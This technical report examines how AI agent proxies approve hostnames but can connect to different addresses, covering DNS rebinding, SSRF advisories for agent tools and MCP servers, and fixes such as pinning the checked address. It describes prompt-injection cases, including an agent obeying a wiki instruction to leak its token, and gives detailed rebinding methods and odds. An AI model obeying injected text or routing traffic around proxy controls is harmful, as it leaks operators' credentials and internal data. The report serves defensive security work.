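# The gap between approving a hostname and connecting to an address in AI agent proxies

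## How an approved hostname becomes a connection

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads files and calls outside services to carry out a task. Operators often let an agent reach the network only through a proxy, a separate program that decides whether to permit each request and makes the connection on the agent's behalf. The proxy's rules usually list hostnames, such as github.com, but Internet connections go to numeric IP addresses, so some program has to turn the name into an address. The check-to-connection gap is a flaw that lets the address change after the proxy has approved the name, so the traffic may go to a different machine from the one approved.

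In this report, *approval* means the proxy's decision to permit a request to a given hostname. The *connection target* is the IP address and port the proxy actually connects to.

### Why agents sit behind a proxy

The main worry is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a file or on a web page and acts on it as though its operator had written it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions. Ordinary model error can do similar damage. Anthropic designs its models to resist injection but still recommends network controls, because a proxy that blocks an unknown server keeps customer data from going there, whatever led the model to send it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes much the same arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent, with a network policy that allows expected destinations,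 blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The allowlist, the list of permitted hostnames, limits where an agent can send things. Operators have a second measure to protect the agent's own access keys, which are also worth stealing. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a maker of machine-learning software, begins with a shortcut many developers would take, which is to put an access token in the environment of the container where the agent runs its commands. The agent then reads an instruction in a wiki page to make a web request with the token in the URL. It complies, and the token is recorded in a stranger's access log without causing a crash or an alert.

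A credential-injecting proxy holds the real token and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent, so the agent never holds the token. In ZenML's demonstration, the agent requests a page on wiki.local with no token attached. The proxy recognises the hostname, adds an authorisation header containing the token, and forwards the request, which succeeds. The same request sent straight to the wiki fails with a 401 (unauthorised) error.

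Some programs will not start without something that looks like a key, so these systems often give the agent a placeholder. In the sandboxes that Docker's *Credentials* documents, the agent's environment holds a dummy value such as "proxy-managed", and the proxy on the host overwrites the authentication header with the real value. Gondolin, which runs agents' code in a virtual machine, generates a random placeholder for each secret. According to Gondolin's *Secrets Handling*, the host swaps in the real value only for hostnames the operator has listed for that secret, and blocks any request carrying the placeholder elsewhere.

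In all of these designs, the hostname determines both whether the connection is allowed and whether the secret is released. ZenML acknowledges that the demonstration proxy checks little else and adds the header to any call to an allowed host, whatever the path or method.

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, and a proxy that only relays the encrypted bytes cannot insert a secret into them. It has to terminate TLS, which means decrypting the agent's request, editing it and encrypting it again before sending it on. *Security & Architecture*, from Infisical, a company that makes software for managing secrets, describes a proxy that does this. The proxy creates a certificate for the exact hostname that the agent requested, and the agent accepts it because the operator has installed the proxy's root certificate on the agent's machine. The proxy then makes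 a separate HTTPS connection to the real service, with normal certificate verification. It inserts the secret after decrypting the agent's request and before encrypting it again for this second connection.

### From a name to an address

Suppose that an agent asks for a document from files.partner.example, a file service that a partner company runs, and that the operator has put this hostname on the allowlist. The honest answer to the question "what is its address?" is 203.0.113.10. (The standards reserve both the .example ending and that block of addresses for documentation, so here 203.0.113.10 plays the part of an ordinary public address.)

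In the example, the proxy's machine can also reach two other addresses. An internal service is at 10.0.0.5, in the private range 10.0.0.0/8, which contains every address whose first number is 10. The metadata service is at 169.254.169.254 and gives a cloud machine its configuration and often temporary credentials. An outsider who could make the proxy connect to either address would have achieved server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server or tool send a request to a place its operator did not intend.

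Resolution finds the address for a hostname. The Domain Name System (DNS) is a distributed directory of records about hostnames. An A record holds a four-byte IPv4 address, and an AAAA record holds a sixteen-byte IPv6 address. A program that wants both has to send two queries. The program normally hands them to a local stub resolver, which passes them to a recursive resolver. The recursive resolver either answers from its cache or asks other servers until it reaches the authoritative one, where the owner of partner.example (or a company acting for the owner) keeps the records.

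The answer may be a CNAME record, which makes one hostname an alias for another. The lookup then starts again with the second name. So files.partner.example could legitimately lead through a hosting company's hostname that is not on the operator's allowlist.

Each record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a cache may keep it before asking again. The IETF, which standardises Internet protocols, gives the permitted range as 0 to 2,147,483,647 seconds (about 68 years) in a 2024 glossary of DNS terms. The TTL is a maximum, so a cache's operator may shorten it, but some servers are known to ignore very short TTLs, against the advice of the original standard. Two programs that look up files.partner.example in the same second through different caches can therefore receive answers of different ages without any malfunction.

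A hostname can also have several addresses at once, so the connecting program has to choose among them. *Happy Eyeballs Version 2* (Schinazi and Pauly, 2017) specifies a procedure for doing this quickly. The program asks for IPv6 addresses and, immediately afterwards, for IPv4 ones. It can proceed with only one answer, but if the IPv4 answer comes first, it waits up to 50 milliseconds for the IPv6 one. It sorts the addresses it has, alternating between the two families, and tries the first. If no connection has succeeded after a delay (250 milliseconds is a recommended default), it tries the second while the first attempt is still running, and so on down the list. It adds any addresses that arrive in the meantime to the list. When one attempt succeeds, the program uses that connection and cancels the other attempts.

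When a proxy opens the connection to the outside server, it may well use a networking library that connects to whichever of the hostname's addresses answers fastest. The code that requested "a connection to files.partner.example" may never receive the address that was used.

### One request, step by step

Take the simplest case, in which the agent gives the proxy a hostname and the proxy does everything else, including adding a secret. Implementations differ in the details and sometimes in the order, but the work comes to this:

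| Step | What the proxy does in the example | Name or address |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the hostname | Takes files.partner.example and port 443 from the request | Name |
| 2. Match the allowlist | Finds the hostname on the list and approves it | Name |
| 3. Resolve | Looks up the hostname and receives 203.0.113.10 | Name in, address out |
| 4. Choose an address | Picks one address if the answer holds several | Address |
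| 5. Open the socket | Connects to 203.0.113.10, port 443 | Address |
| 6. Verify the TLS certificate | Compares the server's certificate with files.partner.example | Name |
| 7. Add the secret | Finds the secret listed for files.partner.example and inserts it | Name |
| 8. Send | Writes the finished request to the open socket | Address |

The proxy applies the operator's rules to the hostname at steps 2 and 7, but step 8 sends the data through a socket that step 5 connected to an address. Only step 3 resolves the name to an address, and if a later step repeats the lookup, the address may change. Step 6 checks the server's certificate against the name after the socket has opened, which protects against a wrong server, but plain HTTP has no such step. Where the proxy only relays encrypted traffic, it does not perform steps 6 and 7, and the program on the agent's side verifies the certificate.

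Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a current example of approval by name. Anthropic documents an optional sandbox for the shell commands the agent runs. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to the sandbox proxy. The built-in proxy enforces the allowlist on the requested hostname. Until version 2.1.284, it then connected to whatever address that hostname resolved to. Newer versions refuse the connection if the hostname resolves only to local addresses. These include 169.254.169.254 but not private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, because companies have intranet sites there that an agent may legitimately need. If files.partner.example resolved to 10.0.0.5, the connection would still go through.

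Codex also starts by matching the hostname against its rules. Before allowing a hostname, it makes what OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls a "best-effort" check of the DNS answer. By default, it blocks local and private addresses.

Anthropic also warns of a related but separate problem, domain fronting. Its proxy does not decrypt TLS traffic by default, so code in the sandbox may be able to give the proxy an allowed hostname and then request a different site from the server inside the encrypted connection. The mismatch is between two hostnames, so fronting can work even when the proxy connects to the correct address for the allowed hostname.

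### Explicit and transparent proxies

The table assumed that the proxy receives a hostname. Whether it does depends on how the agent's traffic gets there.

With an explicit proxy, the client knowingly tells the proxy which name or address it wants to reach. The client usually learns of the proxy from environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which common tools like curl, npm and git respect. For an encrypted site, the client sends an HTTP CONNECT request whose target contains only a host and a port, such as files.partner.example:443. The proxy opens the connection, reports success, and then forwards data in both directions, without reading it, until the tunnel closes. (A proxy that terminates TLS answers the same CONNECT request but then decrypts the traffic.) *CONNECT request method*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, states that the host may be a registered hostname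 or an IP address. The agent can therefore ask for 203.0.113.10:443 instead, in which case steps 1 to 3 have no name to work on.

SOCKS5, an older protocol that relays many kinds of connections besides web traffic, records the same choice in a single byte. *SOCKS Protocol Version 5* (Leech, Ganis and colleagues, 1996) puts an "address type" field before the destination in each request, with 1 for an IPv4 address, 3 for a domain name and 4 for an IPv6 address. With type 3, the proxy has to find the address itself. With types 1 and 4, the client has already settled the address, by a DNS lookup or in some other way, and the request doesn't show how. Claude Code's proxy applies its check for local addresses only to hostnames. It handles requests for bare IP addresses according to the allowed domains and the user's permission mode.

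A transparent proxy intercepts connections that the client has already addressed to an IP address. Operators use one because some programs ignore the environment variables. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the fetch() function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. A firewall rule on the agent's machine can redirect traffic from such programs to the proxy.

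The program, however, connects as if it were talking directly to the server, so it does its own DNS lookup first. The proxy receives a connection bound for 203.0.113.10, with no separate request that names a host. To apply a rule about files.partner.example, the proxy has to find the name in the first data the client sends, either in the server-name field of the TLS greeting or in the Host header of a plain HTTP request. The agent's side writes both fields, and it also chooses the address before the proxy sees the connection.

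## The gap between the check and the connection

Many programs try to keep an approved hostname from leading to an internal service by looking up the name first and refusing the request if DNS returns an internal address. The check is reasonable, but separate code then opens the connection, and often nothing ensures that it connects to the address that was checked.

### Stating the flaw exactly

The addresses that a hostname lookup returns can change over time. The checking code looks up a hostname and tests addresses from the result against the operator's rules. Later, the program opens a socket to an address. The check protects this connection only if that address is one that the code tested and passed. The check-to-connection gap is any arrangement of code in which the program can connect to an address that did not pass the check. Programmers call this general kind of fault time-of-check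 to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

Suppose the lookup at *t1* returns 203.0.113.10, a public address, so *T* contains only that address. The checking code correctly approves it, but the HTTP client then does its own lookup at *t2*, receives 10.0.0.5 and connects to the internal service at that unchecked address.

There are several ways for *a* to end up outside *T*:

- The DNS answer changes between *t1* and *t2*.
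- The two lookups go through different caches.
- The hostname has several addresses and the checking code tested only one of them.
- The checking code never looked up the name, so *T* is empty.

Only the first of these is a race in the strict sense. An address outside *T* may be harmless. Large websites often change their addresses, and a program with this flaw will connect to them without trouble for years, which is probably one reason ordinary testing doesn't catch it.

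Most published cases come from tools that fetch web pages for agents and from gateways between agents and their tools. Few of these tools and gateways have an allowlist like the one described above. Most accept nearly any hostname and try to refuse internal addresses. This makes the flaw easier to exploit because an attacker can supply their own hostname, but an allowlisting proxy has to take the same step from hostname to address.

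### The same race in the file system

Operating systems had this problem long before agents did. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied Unix programs in which "the binding of a name to an object changes between repeated references". Applying their method for detecting possible cases revealed a previously unknown flaw.

The standard example involves two system calls, access and open. Some Unix programs run with an administrator's privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. Before writing to a file the user has named, such a program calls access to check whether the user may write to it, then calls open. Both calls take the file's name. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file between the two calls, the program opens the password file after checking permission only for the original file.

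Drew Dean and Alan Hu examined this pair of calls in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004). They argued that a portable program could not completely remove the race with the calls then available, and proposed repeating both calls many times so that an attacker would have to win every round. A year later, Nikita Borisov and colleagues defeated this defense by nesting directories so deeply that each name lookup became slow.

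Opening the file first and examining it afterwards closes the gap. A successful open returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the opened file. The descriptor still refers to the same file even if the user renames it or swaps the link, so a program that reads the owner and permissions through the descriptor is checking the file it will use. According to course notes from the University of Washington, referring to a file by its name where a descriptor would do creates the race.

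In a network connection, a literal IP address or an open socket can serve the same purpose as a file descriptor. Connecting to 203.0.113.10 requires no lookup, so a DNS change cannot affect where the connection goes. With an open socket, the program can read the remote address from the operating system and check it before sending anything. The socket is more like a descriptor because it is already attached to one particular machine. A hostname is like a file name, and a program that passes the hostname from its checking code to its HTTP client has made the mistake that Bishop and Dilger described.

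### Checks that never look up the name

In 2026, researchers reported a series of weaknesses in the web tools of PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of AI agents. Its "spider tools" let an agent fetch a page or extract the page's links and text. Before the fetch, a guard function checks whether the URL's host is safe.

An early version of the guard compared the host with a short list of strings such as "localhost" and 127.0.0.1, the loopback address a machine uses to reach itself. Rapid7's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-47390*, describes how other spellings of a loopback address got past the guard. Software will accept an IPv4 address written as a single decimal integer or in hexadecimal, for example. The developers updated the guard to recognise these spellings.

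The guard still did not look up the addresses behind hostnames. In *praisonaiagents*, the security researcher Kai Aizen checked each branch of the function and found that every test worked on the text of the host. When an ordinary name failed to parse as an address, the code suppressed the error and the function returned "not blocked". The developers had described the function as catching hostnames that resolve to internal targets. To confirm that it did not, Aizen replaced Python's lookup function with one that raises an error whenever it is called. The guard approved the test hostname without triggering the error, so it had not attempted a lookup.

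A domain owner can publish an ordinary, permanent A record pointing to 169.254.169.254, and the guard will pass the name every time, so the attack doesn't depend on timing. The attacker may not even need a domain. NVD's *CVE-2026-55526 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the example of 127.0.0.1.nip.io, a name under a public service that answers each query with whatever address the name contains. The guard's list included the metadata service's address, so the developers clearly meant to protect it. Aizen notes that a different file in the same package already did this check correctly, by looking up the host and testing every address in the answer.

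In the notation above, *T* is empty and *A(h, t)* never changes. This is only loosely a TOCTOU flaw, since the program never checked the address. It belongs here because the result is the same (an approved name and an unchecked connection target) and because the obvious fix leads to the next problem.

A parsing error is a different fault. GCVE's *GHSA-q9pw-vmhh-384g* (2026), also about PraisonAI, describes one in which the checking code and the HTTP library read different hosts from the same URL, so the program checked the wrong host.

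### Clients that look up the name again

PraisonAI has another fetching tool, web_crawl. GCVE's *GHSA-QQ9R-63F6-V542* (2026), published in April, describes a version that passed any URL to the HTTP client without checking the host. The developers later added a check. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55524 Detail*, it resolved the hostname once, rejected private, loopback and link-local addresses (the link-local range includes 169.254.169.254), and then passed the original URL to the client. The client resolved the hostname again when it connected, and no code checked the second result.

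The gap between the check and the connection is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. An attacker who controls the hostname's DNS records can exploit it through DNS rebinding, answering the first lookup with a public address and the second with an internal one. The tool then returns the internal page to the agent like any other web page.

The same entry covers redirects, which also defeat a check made once at the start. The client first connects to the server that the program checked, and that server's reply sends it to a new URL without any change in DNS answers. The program needs to repeat the whole procedure for each redirect, but fixing redirects does not fix the second lookup.

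Sim Studio, an open-source platform for building AI agents, had the same fault in two endpoints, a proxy and one that fetches files for parsing. *SSRF Vulnerability*, by aydinnyunus, who found the fault, describes code that checked the URL's format, checked whether the hostname resolved to a private address, and then fetched the URL by hostname. The developers fixed it by pinning the address. Their new validation function returns the address it tested, and the fetch goes to that address, with the original hostname kept in the Host header.

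The time between *t1* and *t2* is usually short, but in one PraisonAI case it could be very long. A user who submits a job can give a webhook, a URL that the program calls when the job ends. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3519*, the program looked up the webhook's hostname on submission and rejected internal addresses, stored the URL as text, and ran the job. It then created a new HTTP client, which looked up the hostname again. If the two lookups were milliseconds apart, a DNS cache might well give both the same answer. Nobody can count on that when a job runs for an hour, particularly since the hostname's owner chooses the TTL, which limits how long an answer is cached. Debian's *CVE-2026-60091* describes the attack as "blind", meaning the attacker can make the request but doesn't see the reply.

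### What PraisonAI's fixes closed

The comparison below shows the fixes to the two fetching tools. Version numbers refer to praisonaiagents, the package that contains both tools.

| Version | Tool | What the fix addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5.128 | web_crawl | URLs that lead directly to an internal address |
| 1.6.40 | Spider tools | Other spellings of loopback addresses |
| 1.6.58 | Spider tools | Hostnames that the guard never looked up |
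| 1.6.58 | web_crawl | Redirects to internal addresses |
| 1.6.59 | Spider tools | Redirects to internal addresses |
| 1.6.78 | web_crawl | The client's second lookup |

The sources disagree about which versions contain the fixes. GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026), which covers Aizen's finding, gives 1.6.59 as the first safe version of the spider tools, while NVD gives 1.6.58. The conflict over web_crawl is more important. NVD lists both redirects and rebinding as fixed in 1.6.58, and the security company SecureLayer7, in *CVE-2026-55524*, adds that this version pins the address. But VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 DNS Rebinding SSRF via web_crawl* reports that every version before 1.6.78 checks the hostname, then looks it up again when connecting, without pinning the address. Either 1.6.58 never pinned the address or some route around the pin remained. In both cases, an operator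 who upgraded only to 1.6.58 was still exposed to rebinding.

Version 1.6.58 changed the spider tools' guard to look up the hostname and refuse it if the lookup fails. This blocks Aizen's case, in which a static DNS record points to an internal address. However, the guard and the HTTP client now do separate lookups, as they already did for web_crawl.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3531* (2026) provides evidence for this, although it reports a different problem: the spider tools followed redirects to internal services. The researcher wanted to show this without contacting any outside machine, so the test faked the DNS. When the guard looked up a made-up hostname, it received a public address, but when the HTTP client looked up the same hostname, it received 127.0.0.1, where the researcher was running a small server that issued the redirect. The tool followed the redirect and returned the internal service's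 secret text. When the researcher reran the test with redirects turned off, the tool no longer reached the internal service, which the researcher counted as proof that the suggested fix would work.

It would work for redirects. But in that second run the tool still connected to the redirecting server, which was on a loopback address that the guard is meant to refuse. The researcher was using that server as a stand-in for a machine on the public Internet, so had no reason to remark on the connection. Still, the run shows the guard approving one address and the client connecting to another. The test replaced the lookup function inside the program, so it proves that there were two separate lookups, but it doesn't show how easily an outsider could make real DNS servers give two different answers.

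Each report described one way past PraisonAI's guard, and the developers, who were not unusually careless, fixed only that one. SecureLayer7 points out in its page on *CVE-2026-55526* that they had added a lookup to web_crawl but not to the spider tools. If every tool had opened outbound connections through a single function, they could have made the repair in one place.

### One address tested, several available

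The check in web_crawl used gethostbyname, an old function still common in Python code. It returns only one IPv4 address, even if the hostname has several, and never returns an IPv6 address.

Suppose a hostname has an A record for 203.0.113.10 and an AAAA record for fd00::5, an address in IPv6's private range. The checking code calls gethostbyname, gets 203.0.113.10 and approves the hostname. An HTTP client that follows the Happy Eyeballs procedure normally tries IPv6 first, so it connects to fd00::5. The DNS records did not change, and the result would be the same if both lookups happened at the same instant.

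A hostname with two A records can cause similar trouble. If the records are 203.0.113.10 and 10.0.0.5, gethostbyname returns only one of them, and DNS servers often rotate the order of their answers, so the check might refuse the hostname on one attempt and approve it on the next. A client that has both addresses will try 10.0.0.5 if 203.0.113.10 doesn't accept the connection.

The PraisonAI advisories discuss rebinding and redirects and don't report anyone using this route, but it follows from what the function returns. A simple remedy is to call getaddrinfo, which can return both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and refuse the hostname if any of them is internal. NVD says the developers added getaddrinfo when they repaired the spider tools, while SecureLayer7 says they added gethostbyname. If SecureLayer7 were right, the repaired guard would still allow a hostname with a harmless IPv4 record and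 an internal IPv6 one. The test in OSV's redirect report fits NVD's version, since it intercepts calls to getaddrinfo from inside the guard.

Testing every address makes *T* as large as *A(h, t1)*, but a second lookup at *t2* can still return an address outside *T*. If the program instead pins the connection to the one address it tested, it doesn't matter that gethostbyname left out the others.

### A known limitation, written in the code

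IBM's ContextForge is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which agents call tools and data sources. Administrators can use it to test whether a tool server responds. An August 2026 advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-350*, reports that the test function looked up the server's hostname with getaddrinfo, blocked private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses, and by default refused the hostname if the lookup failed. But it then passed the HTTP client the hostname instead of an address it had checked.

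The developers knew about this gap. In a comment above the validation function, they explain that the client will resolve the name again, that an attacker could return a public address first and a private one second, and that the real fix is to pin the tested address into the connection. In a second comment, where the program calls the function, they note that the allowlist check and the SSRF check both resolve the name, and that the request then resolves it "a third time". The two checks could therefore pass on different addresses, and the connection could go to a third. This is a weaker form of Dean and Hu's repeated checking. The extra lookups give an attacker more answers to get right, but the last lookup still determines where the data goes.

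ContextForge also had one setting for blocked networks and another for failed lookups, but both applied only during validation, so neither protected the client's own lookup. The risk was moderate because an attacker needed a login with a specific permission, and the operator had to have enabled an administrative interface that is off by default. IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.0.3.

Other developers have written similar warnings. *url_guard.rs*, a source file on docs.rs from a gateway that forwards requests to language-model providers, checks every address the lookup returns. Its opening comment warns that a malicious DNS server could still give a different address to the actual connection. The comment lists enforcement at connection time as out of scope and advises worried operators to block private address ranges in the network.

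That guard also lets a request proceed when its lookup fails. According to its comments, this is harmless because the client's lookup will fail too. But the hostname's owner can leave the first query unanswered and answer the second, so the client connects to an address the guard never checked, as in PraisonAI's original spider tools. Refusing a hostname whenever the lookup fails, as ContextForge did, prevents this but occasionally requires a retry.

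Developers who document this flaw probably still ship it partly because HTTP libraries take a URL, then resolve the hostname and connect on their own. Checking a URL before calling the library takes one extra line, whereas controlling which address the library uses means replacing part of its connection code, as the ContextForge comments acknowledge. A checking function that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" adds to the problem because it discards the addresses it has just tested. Another Rust guard published on docs.rs returns those addresses, expressly so that the calling code can pin the connection.

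### How common the flaw is

Nobody seems to have counted how many agent proxies have a gap between the check and the connection. The available figures cover all kinds of SSRF, including cases where the program makes no check at all.

The best historical study, *SSRF vs. Developers* (Malte Wessels and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024), analysed 27,078 open-source PHP applications and found 237 paths by which user input could reach a function that makes outbound requests. Nearly all of the paths were vulnerable, and only two applications had implemented such requests safely. These were conventional web applications written before most agent tools existed, but their developers also had to fetch URLs that somebody else had chosen. The security company CloudSEK cites a BlueRock Security analysis of more than 7,000 MCP servers that found 36.7% of them vulnerable to SSRF.

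Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, alerted them. The five were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would all make this mistake.

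Most of the mistakes seem to have been missing checks. *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (MITRE, 2026), a CVE record filed by Google, describes an HTTP client in MCP Toolbox for Databases 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 that followed redirects freely and never checked the address it was connecting to. At JPMorgan, one documentation tool checked domains against an allowlist, while a related tool fetched any URL it received. Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting certain endpoint settings to Google's own API hosts, which is a rule about hostnames. The French server fetched URLs supplied by other parties. Stanciuc's general description of servers that build a request without checking where the address resolves also covers Tangerang. None of the five accounts describes a check that passed on one DNS answer before the connection used another.

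So these cases are good evidence that developers forget to check the address, but weak evidence about how often a second lookup defeats the check once they have added it. They also aren't a random sample, since one person went looking for the flaw and reported where he found it. Google's repair included a guard against DNS rebinding as well as lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges, so it dealt with the second lookup right away, while PraisonAI's developers got to it only after several rounds.

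Available testing tools may also undercount servers that look up a hostname again after checking it. Mohiuddin, in an Internet-Draft (a working document posted to the IETF), describes mcp-safeguard, an automatic tester for MCP servers. To test for SSRF, it sends a harmless request to an outside host, a request that redirects to a restricted address, and a direct request for the metadata service. Those probes will detect a server that has no check or ignores redirects. A server that looks up the name, tests the answer carefully and then lets its client look up the name again would pass all three. To detect that server, the tester would need a hostname whose DNS answer changes between lookups.

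OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a critical SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, a tool that fetches web content for agents. The flaw was present from version 1.1.0 until it was fixed in 1.2.0. One of the two faulty functions is called validateResolvedIp, so the developer had evidently thought about checking the address as well as the hostname.

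## DNS rebinding

A domain's owner controls what its authoritative DNS servers answer and can change the answer at any time, so two lookups of one hostname can return different addresses without anyone breaking into a DNS server. In DNS rebinding, the owner first returns an address that passes a program's check, then returns a different one for the connection.

### How the answers change

Suppose an attacker controls the DNS records for files.partner.example and publishes the public address 203.0.113.10 with a TTL of one second. The proxy's checking code looks up the name, receives this address and approves the request. The attacker then changes the record to 10.0.0.5. If the HTTP client looks up the name two seconds later, the cached answer has expired, so the resolver queries the attacker's DNS server again and the client connects to an internal service at 10.0.0.5.

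Most programs connect within milliseconds of their check, so an attacker who changes the DNS record at a set time will usually miss the interval. A DNS server can avoid this problem by counting queries and changing its answer after the first. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) describes one such server, built for experiments on web browsers. Each attempt used a fresh subdomain containing a random number. The server answered the first query for that subdomain with the attacker's address and a TTL of zero, which tells caches not to keep the answer. It answered every later query with the target's address. Against the proxy, such a server would return 203.0.113.10 for the check and 10.0.0.5 for the connection, even if the two lookups were a millisecond apart.

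The attacker can also put both addresses in a single answer. The server at 203.0.113.10 refuses the connection, and the client moves on to 10.0.0.5. Jackson and colleagues found that Internet Explorer 7, which kept a DNS answer for 30 minutes, would still switch to another address from the same answer within a second. This method works against a program that tests only the first address, but not against one that tests every address in the answer and connects only to the addresses it tested.

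An attacker can target an internal service without knowing its address. The later DNS answer can be a CNAME record pointing to the service's internal hostname, which is often easy to guess, and the victim's own resolver then looks up the address.

### Why a narrow window is no defence

Counting queries can fail because a resolver may repeat a query or a program may look up the name more often than the attacker expects. An attacker who knows nothing about the number or timing of the lookups can instead answer at random.

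If each lookup independently returns the public address with probability *p* and the internal address with probability 1 − *p*, an attempt succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), because the check must receive the public address and the connection must then receive the internal one. This probability is largest when *p* is 1/2, at 1/4. Half of the attempts are then refused because the check receives the internal address, and another quarter connect to the attacker's own public server and achieve nothing.

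A one-in-four chance is enough for an attacker who can try again. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (3/4)^*n*, which is about 94% for ten attempts. This probability doesn't depend on the time between the two lookups, so making the program faster doesn't change it. An agent may well retry a failed request without prompting, and an attacker can use instructions injected into a web page to get it to fetch ten links.

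Repeating the check gives limited protection. With two checks before the connection, as in ContextForge, the attack succeeds with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The attacker's best choice is *p* = 2/3, which gives a success probability of 4/27, or about 15% per attempt and 80% over ten attempts.

Repeated attempts make the attack easier to detect. With a single check and *p* at 1/2, an attacker who makes ten attempts has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of never triggering a refusal. A log entry showing that an outside hostname resolved to an internal address therefore deserves attention, although an attacker's DNS server that counts queries correctly may never cause one.

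### Caching and signed answers

The calculation is valid only for independent lookups, and lookups that share a cache are not independent. If the connecting code receives a cached copy of the answer that the checking code has just tested, the attempt fails. If this happens nine times in ten, the chance of success falls from 25% to 2.5% per attempt. The chance of at least one success is then about 22% in ten attempts, but still about 92% in a hundred.

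DNS caching has partly limited rebinding in practice. When Jackson and colleagues tried rebinding through a web advertisement in 2007, it worked on 70.0% of Windows machines and 36.4% of Macs. They attribute the difference to the Mac operating system, which cached DNS answers even when the TTL was zero.

A cache can also hide the gap from the developer, because the test machine may return the same answer twice even if the program does nothing to ensure it. If a shared cache kept answers for at least a minute, two lookups in quick succession would return the same answer, but this would not protect PraisonAI's delayed webhooks. Browser makers used long cache lifetimes as a defence and called this "pinning", but a cached answer can expire, unlike the pinned address in Sim Studio's fix.

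DNSSEC, the system for signing DNS records, doesn't help against an attacker who owns the domain. Its signatures let a resolver verify that an answer came from the holder of the domain's signing key and that nobody altered it on the way. The attacker holds that key and can sign both 203.0.113.10 and 10.0.0.5, so both answers are authentic. DNSSEC helps against attackers who forge answers for somebody else's domain.

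### What has to be true for the attack to work

Against an agent's proxy, rebinding depends on four conditions:

1. The attacker controls the DNS answers for some hostname.
2. The proxy's policy approves that hostname.
3. The proxy looks up the name again after checking it, or accepts an internal address in the first place.
4. Something useful is listening at the internal address.

Controlling the DNS of *some* hostname is trivial, since anyone can register a domain for a few dollars. Whether the policy will approve a hostname that the attacker controls depends heavily on the kind of policy:

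| Policy | DNS answers the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Exact allowlist containing files.partner.example | Those for that hostname, or for a name to which it is an alias |
| Wildcard allowlist containing *.partner.example | Those for any one subdomain, including a forgotten one |
| Open policy with a blocklist | Those for any domain not on the blocklist, including one registered that morning |

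An exact allowlist of well-run services is a strong obstacle to DNS rebinding. To rebind github.com, an attacker would have to take over GitHub's DNS. The proxy still has the gap, but few attackers could exploit it.

The rebinding risk of a wildcard depends on who controls the addresses under it. Allowing a wildcard for a company's own domain means trusting everyone who manages any part of its DNS. A wildcard for a dynamic DNS service extends that trust to anyone who opens an account, because customers choose the addresses of their own subdomains. On an ordinary web-hosting platform, customers usually control the content of their subdomain but not its address. They can't rebind it, though they can still receive whatever an agent sends there.

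The first two conditions nearly always hold under an open policy, which most of the fetching tools with published flaws had. Blocking the attacker's hostname does little because the attacker can use a new one for the next attempt.

Abandoned DNS records are the main reason not to rely entirely on an exact allowlist. Suppose files.partner.example is an alias for a hostname under a hosting company's domain. The company closes and its domain expires, but the partner forgets to delete the alias. A stranger who registers the expired domain can then decide which address files.partner.example resolves to. That hostname is still on the operator's allowlist, and the agent may request a file from it during normal work, without any prompt injection.

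The same can happen if partner.example delegates the subdomain to name servers whose domain has lapsed. DNSSEC can help here if partner.example publishes a fingerprint of the old signing key. The stranger lacks that key, so a resolver that verifies signatures will reject the new answers. DNSSEC can't help with the expired alias, because there the stranger legitimately owns the domain that supplies the address.

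Other abandoned records give an attacker less control. If the alias points to a deleted account at a hosting company that still exists, a stranger may be able to claim the account name and serve files from it. The hosting company still runs the DNS, so the stranger usually can't make the name resolve to 10.0.0.5. But the approved hostname then serves the stranger's files, and checking for internal addresses won't detect that.

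Some proxies are vulnerable even if they look up a hostname only once. Claude Code's sandbox proxy accepts private addresses, so an attacker who controls an allowed hostname can point it to 10.0.0.5 and leave it there.

The last condition may not hold. Rebinding changes the address but not the port, so the internal service has to listen on the port in the approved request. If the request uses HTTPS, the service also has to present a valid certificate for files.partner.example. Internal services almost never have one, and a client that verifies certificates will stop before sending the request. But many internal services use plain HTTP, which needs no certificate. And where the proxy only relays encrypted traffic, a compromised agent can run a program that skips verification.

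### The browser form of the attack

Much of the published work on DNS rebinding concerns a different attack, in which a web page reaches a service on the visitor's machine or home network. The visitor's browser makes the connection, and the agent's outbound proxy is not involved.

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script can generally read responses only from its own origin, which is the combination of scheme (http or https), hostname and port. The IP address is not part of the origin. *Eradicating Attacks on the Internal Network with Internal Network Policy* (Afek, Bremler-Barr and Noy, 2019) describes the attack. The visitor opens the attacker's page, and its script keeps sending requests to the hostname it came from, which at first resolves to the attacker's server. Once the cached DNS answer expires, the hostname resolves to a device on the visitor's network. The browser sends the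 next request there and lets the script read the reply, because the origin hasn't changed.

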